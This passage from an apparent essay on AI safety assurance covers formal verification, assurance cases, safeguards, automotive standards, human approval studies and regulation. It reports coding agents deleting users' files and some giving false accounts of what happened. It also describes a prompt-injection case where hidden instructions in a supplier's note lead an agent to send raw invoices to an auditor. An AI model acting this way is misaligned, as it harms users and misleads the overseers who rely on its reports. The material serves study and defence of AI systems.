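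- **After:** A's balance is lower by that amount, and B's is higher by the same amount.

A program that makes the transfer and then empties every other account in the bank meets this specification. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, recognised this as the frame problem. The usual remedy is a short extra clause:

modifies balance(A), balance(B)

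The procedure may therefore change only those two balances. The clause is much shorter than a list of everything that stays the same, but it doesn't restrict when a change may happen. If a payroll procedure may modify every employee's record, the clause allows it to change the record of someone whose pay is the same as last month. Borgida and colleagues therefore adapted the explanation-closure axioms that Reiter had used for robots. One such axiom might state that a balance changes only if someone makes a deposit, a withdrawal or a transfer involving that account. While writing these axioms, the programmer may also notice something they forgot to specify.

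The transfer has another fault. If A and B are the same account, the postcondition requires its balance to go both down and up. This problem is common in programs because two variables can hold the address of the same memory cell, so changing the cell through one variable also changes what the other refers to.

### The frame rule

Separation logic deals with this difficulty. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, who developed it with John Reynolds and others, explains that its main addition is the symbol ∗, pronounced "and separately". P ∗ Q is true if the memory in use can be split into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. The frame rule, which its inventors named after the frame problem in AI, is:

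if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F}

In words, if a program turns P into Q, it will also do so when F is true of a separate part of memory, and F will still be true afterwards. The program must not modify any variables that F mentions. The course notes *Software Specification* apply the rule to two memory cells, where x ↦ 0 means that x holds the address of a cell containing 0:

1. The instruction [x] := 2 puts 2 in the cell at x, so {x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}.
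2. The programmer adds the fact that a separate cell, at y, contains 0.
3. By the frame rule, {x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 0}. The cell at y still contains 0.

With an ordinary "and" instead of ∗, the last step could fail, because x and y might be the same cell.

Separation logic also gives some protection against omissions. To prove {P} C {Q}, a programmer has to show that C never touches existing memory outside the part that P describes. If they forget to list a cell that the program changes, the proof fails, whereas someone who leaves an effect out of Reiter's successor state axioms gets no such warning.

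Separation logic works on a large scale. O'Hearn reports that Infer, a tool based on it, caught thousands of bugs a month at Facebook before the code reached users. Researchers also used separation logic to verify a file system that survives crashes.

### Why a kitchen is harder than a computer's memory

Memory suits this method because it consists of numbered cells, and the hardware is supposed to ensure that each basic instruction changes only the cells it specifies.

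A kitchen has no such list of cells. A robot that moves a pan of water onto the stove also changes the temperature of the room and whether a child can reach the handle. Declaring these things separate doesn't make them separate. Similarly, a company's agent that emails a price list to one supplier may change a single mailbox, but if the supplier passes the list to a competitor, the email may also ruin a negotiation. A proof about the email software could establish that the agent sent exactly one message, but not that sending it was harmless.

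Even computer memory does not always behave as the model assumes. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs may still have been valid, but for hardware that behaved better than the real chips.

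### Proposals for provably safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that testing alone is not enough for systems that could do great harm, and they point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a better theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Their proposal has three parts:

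- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

They require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. It can leave out everything else, which makes the task smaller, but someone still has to know what is relevant. One of their examples is a household robot that tidies up without harming anyone. The robot could obey every rule about its own movements and still leave a box on the stairs that someone trips over in the dark. To cover this, the model would have to include people who go downstairs at night without turning on the light.

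A natural objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe in the model for n steps. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The formula is sound, but someone has to justify the value of ε, and effects that nobody thought to model are hard to count.

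A model can also allow for many possibilities instead of predicting one. For example, it might let a person do anything in a large set of behaviours, so the verifier would have to prove that the robot is safe whatever the person does. This guards against surprises, but it can make ordinary work impossible. If a child might appear anywhere in the kitchen at any moment, the verifier may be unable to prove that the robot can safely lift a hot pan. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Sanjit Seshia (one of the people behind the guaranteed-safe proposal) and colleagues similarly warn that a model which allows too much will probably produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice.

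They also reply that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This somewhat weakens the idea that the world is simply unpredictable. But the AI's model might be encoded in its connection strengths, where nobody can check it. The reply also doesn't cover accidents that require little planning ability, such as deleting a database.

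Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. An outsider who notices that the household robot's model has no stairs can object before anyone uses the robot, whereas an assumption that nobody wrote down is harder to find.

Some narrower goals avoid most of these difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser refuses sequences on a fixed list would take little biology, but proving that it will never make anything harmful would take a great deal, because someone would have to predict what a new sequence does in the body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that this sort of modelling would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".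 It supports using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since 2024, which helps with the verifier more than with discovering what the model has left out.

Experience in aviation suggests that this gap matters. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide making a critical system safe into eight steps and find only three in the guaranteed-safe proposal: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system against them. The missing steps include looking for hazards and checking that the requirements cover them all. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure, although engineers use very little formal proof. They trace the failures to the checking of requirements. For instance, before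 the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the developers had not properly addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor, which measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

This is good evidence that a proof can fail to rule out the most dangerous mistakes. It does not show that AI will be as easy to verify as aircraft have been, because engineers understand how conventional flight software works. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that learned systems are difficult to verify.

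### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy makes a more fundamental objection, that a mathematical result rules out an automatic test for AI safety. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property.

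A version of the argument for harm, which Yampolskiy quotes from Alfonseca and colleagues, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation T. Write a new program that runs T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every calculation, so the checker cannot exist.

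The usual reply, which Yampolskiy reports fairly, is that designers do not have to verify every possible program, because they can choose one and build it so that they can prove what it does. He quotes Stuart Russell, who says that a finished machine we could treat only as a black box "might as well have arrived from outer space", but that dealing with such a machine is not the task. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) also concludes that developers should build guarantees in from the start instead of trying to align an arbitrary system.

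This reply succeeds against the mathematical argument. Rice's theorem covers the program for adding numbers, yet researchers proved that program correct. A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes returning "don't know". A company that runs only the programs such a checker approves will reject some harmless ones but never run a harmful one, provided the definition of harm is right.

Yampolskiy accepts the reply in theory but doubts it will matter in practice. He notes that a leading machine learning conference could attract more than 10,000 people while a safety workshop there drew about 100, and infers that only about 1% of researchers work on safety. Even if they were ten times as productive as the others, he calculates, there would be about a 91% chance that the first general AI would be an arbitrary system without safety designed in. But attendance at a workshop is a poor measure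 of how a company will design its products. Even if the estimate were right, Rice's theorem would not rule out verifying the particular system a company built.

The number of possible inputs is often a more practical obstacle to proof than Rice's theorem. If a language model can receive any of 50,000 words or word pieces at each position, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 pieces. Checking them all is possible in principle but would take far too long, so a proof would have to exploit some structure in the model.

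Systems that rewrite themselves are harder to verify. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that someone may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. But he proves that even if a system is known to be safe now, no general procedure can determine whether it will still be safe after its next modification. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting automatic certificate. Developers could instead verify each new version before using it and reject any they cannot verify. He regards such methods as sacrifices because they restrict what the system can become. That restriction seems reasonable for an office agent.

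Rice's theorem also assumes that someone has already defined the property exactly. This is easy for the adding program, but it is most of the problem for "do not throw away anything the manager needs", and even a perfect checker would not supply the definition.

### Assurance cases

Since a proof covers only part of what can go wrong, engineers combine it with other evidence in an assurance case. The case starts with a claim about the system in a particular setting. Evidence such as test results or proofs supports the claim, and an argument explains why that evidence is enough. People then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

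Suppose a company wants an agent to delete old files from its accounts department's shared folders. Deleted files go into an archive for 30 days before they disappear for good. A small assurance case might look like this:

- **Claim:** at most one deletion in 100,000 leads to the permanent loss of a file that someone needs.
- **Evidence about the agent:** staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen deletions and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, at most about one deletion in 1,000 is wrong.
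- **Evidence about the archive:** managers secretly put 300 needed files in the archive, and staff noticed and restored all of them within 30 days. At most about one wrong deletion in 100 therefore goes unnoticed.
- **Evidence about permissions:** an engineer proved that the software does not let the agent empty the archive.
- **Argument:** a file is lost only if the agent wrongly deletes it and nobody notices in time. Multiplying one in 1,000 by one in 100 gives one in 100,000.

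Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Supporting the claim directly would take about 300,000 deletions without a loss, each followed for 30 days. The structure of the argument saves much of this testing, but it also creates more places where a mistake could occur.

| Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The staff who checked the deletions did not know which files other people needed | Ask the owners of the files to check them |
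| Some files are needed only for the yearly audit, so nobody misses them within 30 days | Keep deleted files until after the audit |
| The agent can overwrite a file with a blank page, which does not count as a deletion | Keep earlier versions of every file |
| The developer has replaced the model since the tests | Repeat the tests before using the new model |

The blank page example has the same problem as the bank transfer example. The engineer proved that the agent could not empty the archive, but nobody had specified that it must leave the contents of other files alone. In the yearly audit example, the people who wrote the assurance case failed to use common sense. An accountant would probably have spotted the mistake at once.

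Bloomfield and Rushby want the final case to be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining doubt could overturn its conclusion. This standard is very demanding because people can't list every defeater, just as they can't list every condition for crossing a river in a boat. Bloomfield and Rushby also value the case as a way for other people to challenge the decision to use a system. This benefit is more modest, but it doesn't require a complete list. The company could give the case to its accountants and ask each of them how it could go wrong.

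### Assuring the AI or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to support a claim like the one about deleted files. The trustworthiness perspective seeks assurance for the AI component itself, through careful training, analysis and testing. A company might, for example, train and test the agent until it hardly ever deleted the wrong file. The dependability perspective relies on the component as little as possible and surrounds it with simpler safeguards that engineers understand well. Here the company would assume that the agent will make mistakes and rely on the archive. Most real systems would fall between the two, as the assurance case above does when it multiplies the agent's error rate by the archive's.

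They favour the second approach and consider guaranteed-safe AI speculative. Engineers have long done something similar with bought-in software of uncertain quality. A safeguard can also be much simpler than the system it protects. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a safeguard can detect that the core is leaving its safe range from a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of what is happening inside.

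But a safeguard has to recognise the danger. How simple it can be depends on what it has to recognise:

| Danger | Safeguard | What it has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| An agent overpays a supplier | Block payments above £500 until a person approves them | The amount |
| A robot arm crushes someone's hand | Stop the arm when it meets too much resistance | The force |
| A robot throws away a contract | Check each item before it goes in the bin | What the paper is and whether anyone still needs it |
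| An agent sends a supplier confidential comments | Check each message before it goes out | What the comments reveal and who should not know it |

The designer of the payment limit needs common sense, but the limit can then run without it. An agent could still make ten mistaken payments of £400, so the designer also needs to think of a daily limit. The last two safeguards need much the same knowledge as the agent they guard. If another language model does the checking, it may miss the same contract for the same reason.

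Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty. A safeguard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually takes AI. They therefore propose guarding the AI-based safeguard with layers of simpler or different systems, the last of which uses conventional engineering. This helps if the layers fail for different reasons, but if none of them has common sense, it cannot help with a danger that only common sense would reveal.

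Changing a system's default behaviour sometimes makes it easier to recognise when a safeguard is needed. If a driverless taxi stays still after any collision, as Koopman in effect recommended after the Cruise accident, its safeguard only has to detect the collision, not which part of the car was hit. This works where there is a safe state to fall back on, such as a parked car or an unsent email, but it would not work for a car that had stopped on a railway crossing.

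Cautious safeguards also raise false alarms. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in every 1,000 actions, and a safeguard catches 99% of these attempts but also blocks 2% of harmless actions. In 1,000 actions it will raise about 21 alarms, only one of them real, and staff may start approving everything it blocks.

An archive avoids this trade-off because it keeps every deleted file, whether or not the deletion was a mistake. The company can recover a contract that the agent wrongly deleted if someone notices in time. But once a supplier has read confidential comments, the company can't undo the disclosure, so a safeguard against that mistake has to recognise it before the agent sends the message.

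## Managing the risk that remains

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and no safeguard covers every danger its designer failed to think of, so the people who run an AI system always have some risk left to manage. They usually list the hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and deal with the worst. But failures of common sense tend to come from things nobody listed, which therefore get no estimate and no safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance.

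### How ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios

Carmakers have a standard for part of this problem, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a car's design, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. For example, a car may fail to handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put the sign in its specification, or its emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake on a highway.

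The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), sorts driving scenarios into four areas, which the current edition keeps. These were the goals for each:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Keep this area as large as possible | Improve the car or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | No action | Find as many as reasonable effort allows, so that they become known |

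In Tempe, a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk was a known unsafe scenario, because Uber's operators had encountered such pedestrians. Under this scheme, Uber would have had to improve the software or restrict where the cars drove. A pedestrian thrown into a taxi's path by another car was probably an unknown scenario for Cruise.

Developers look for unknown unsafe scenarios with random inputs, simulations, rare conditions and long drives by fleets of test cars. They must also argue that the risk from the scenarios they did not find is acceptable. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that this takes statistical testing, and that the size of the area of unknown unsafe scenarios represents their number, not their risk. Suppose developers find and fix 100 unsafe scenarios that each arise once in ten million trips, but miss one that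 arises once in 10,000. The unknown area is much smaller, but the missed scenario arises ten times as often as the other 100 combined.

The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. However, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. A developer can instead set a target, such as a certain number of hours of driving without dangerous behaviour, and the rule of three applies again. Like other field data, records of this driving can reveal unforeseen scenarios, but not those that are very rare.

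*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises the standard's assumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before they release a car. The 2022 edition partly addresses this with a new clause on what to do after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must monitor cars in use, which can include checking whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. If the estimate was too low, however, other road users have already been exposed to the extra danger.

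### Limiting where a system works

The simplest way to deal with a known hazard is to narrow the system's operating domain to exclude it. ISO's 2019 document describes an automatic parking system that could cause an accident if a large item sticks out of the boot, and suggests letting the system park only when the boot is closed. If a snowstorm blocks all of a car's sensors, the car can prompt the driver to take over.

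These limits make a system less useful, and they work only if the system can detect when it has reached one. They also don't protect against hazards inside the domain. The Tempe and San Francisco accidents, for example, both happened on roads where the companies operated their cars.

People may also remove a limit that gets in their way. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that misused files or could have. In one, a user of the coding program Cursor switched off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some programs confine an agent to a restricted area called a sandbox, but this often blocked legitimate work such as running tests, and an agent could still delete files inside the sandbox. Limits would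 still have helped in many cases, since 42% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks involved files outside the agent's project.

### Making actions reversible

A company can also accept that an agent will make mistakes, and set up its systems so that they are easier to undo. For example, an office agent that deletes 200 files a day and makes one error per 1,000 deletions would make an error every five days on average.

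1. It makes 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 errors a day, or one every five days.
2. Deleted files go into a recovery folder, and staff rescue 95% of the files that the agent should have kept.
3. The other 5% are lost for good. That is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 files a day, or one every 100 days.

These are averages. If losses happen independently, the company has only about a 37% chance of getting through a given 100 days without one. If the company gives the agent 2,000 deletions a day, it will lose a file every ten days on average, even though neither the agent nor the folder has become worse.

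Rescuing 99% of the files instead of 95% would extend the average interval from 100 days to 500, the same gain as cutting the agent's error rate to a fifth. Keeping files for longer may be the easier way to achieve this, but it only helps if somebody eventually notices they are missing. A recovery folder also takes up storage, and it keeps copies of files that someone may have had good reason to destroy, such as a former employee's medical records.

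Many agents work without this protection. Of Zhong and colleagues' reports with a known outcome, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and saves a snapshot after each command so that the agent can return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less.

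Some actions, such as an agent reading a password, cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files. YoloFS also covers only files, not payments or emails.

### Releasing in stages and reporting incidents

If a company cannot undo an agent's mistakes, it can release the agent to a small group first. The main benefit is that a fault harms fewer people before the company can respond. A small trial will probably miss rare faults, because by the rule of three it takes about 30,000 requests to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that affects one request in 10,000.

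A trial delays wider use, and some situations will not come up during it. A trial in May will not show which files accountants need in December, and people who volunteer for a trial may watch the agent more closely than later users. The company also needs to document each change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, as Pan and colleagues recommend.

Incident reports can reveal unknown hazards. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because that symbol stands for the home folder in typed commands. Any developer who reads the report can now test for this. But the report came too late for that user, and people can report only what they notice. Where the reports described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% gave a false account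 of what happened. Some users found out only later.

### Whether people can catch the mistakes

A company can also have a person approve each risky action. A confirmation prompt is a request for permission to do one particular thing, unlike a question about what the user wants. It relies on the person to recognise a problem that the system missed.

In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, Peter Denning and John Arquilla define the context problem as a machine's inability to read the situation in which people are using it. Because machines calculate far faster than people, they recommend pairing the two and leaving judgements about context to the person. Their view of machines as "context free" is too strong for current language models, which can use a good deal of context but still miss facts that most people would notice.

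Denning and Arquilla's main example, which shows how the pairing can fail, is a US drone strike that killed a family in Kabul in August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. By their account, an algorithm marked the family's car as a likely suicide bomber's as it approached the airport, and a human operator authorised the strike. They cite news reports that the operator had doubts but too little time to resolve them, and conclude that the algorithm's judgement effectively decided the outcome.

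The US Air Force's own review explained the strike differently and attributed it to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. If confirmation bias was a cause, more time might not have been enough to prevent it, because people who expect a threat tend to interpret what they see as one.

Office workers have more time than drone operators, but the approval prompt may not show them what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

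They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
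| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People made fewer dangerous mistakes when they had more information, but they took longer and refused somewhat more of the legitimate requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the evidence is stronger for giving people more facts than for arranging them in any particular way. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

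Human reviewers may do much worse when danger is rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

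Anthropic used these results to support a feature that replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects. But ordinary users of the agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

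Adding confirmation to the recovery folder would take someone nearly two hours a day, at 33 seconds for each of 200 deletions. If that person caught only 13.6% of the errors, the company would lose a file every 116 days instead of every 100. If they caught 76%, as people did with the best of the four prompts, it would lose one less than once every 400 days, but they might also refuse 28 legitimate deletions a day. The catch rate for this agent would probably be closer to 13.6%, because only one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, whereas half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe.

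People with more time may still check the wrong things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect the researchers had planted. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

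Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of their checks were too general to expose the defect. Supervisors face the relevance problem too, because they have to work out which of many possible checks matters.

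Experience and feedback seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only a few people. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result is based on only six people.

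Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work they must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and designing pauses into agents' work. These ideas are plausible, but the paper does not test them on agents.

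A company would probably do better to ask for fewer approvals and reserve them for actions it cannot undo, because someone who has just approved 50 routine commands may not even read the next one. It should then give reviewers enough time and show them what the action would lead to. Someone who sees that an email would send raw invoices to an auditor has a good chance of recognising the problem.

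### What current rules require

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Pan and colleagues describe its four functions: "govern" covers accountability and control of changes, "map" covers the context of use, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers reducing risks and continuing to improve. The framework also addresses hazards missing from the original list. Under the framework, organisations should track unanticipated risks as well as existing ones, and have procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. The framework sets no limit on how much risk may remain.

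Article 9 of the EU's AI Act will be binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. An agent that tidies office files would probably fall outside it. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process throughout the system's life:

1. They identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
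2. They evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. They evaluate other risks that emerge from data they collect after release.
4. They take measures against the risks they identified, and must judge whatever risk remains to be acceptable.

The first two steps cover only risks that someone could reasonably foresee. Unforeseen risks are considered mainly in the third step, once people are already using the system. ISO 21448 also requires developers to evaluate unknown scenarios before release.

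The Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Supervisors must be aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much, and they must be able to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether supervisors can realistically provide this oversight. The experiments support their objection, because most of the testers who approved the dangerous command could have refused it with one click.

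These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry.

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to check against. The value of the audits will depend largely on whether the auditors ask how a company looks for hazards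 that are not on its list.
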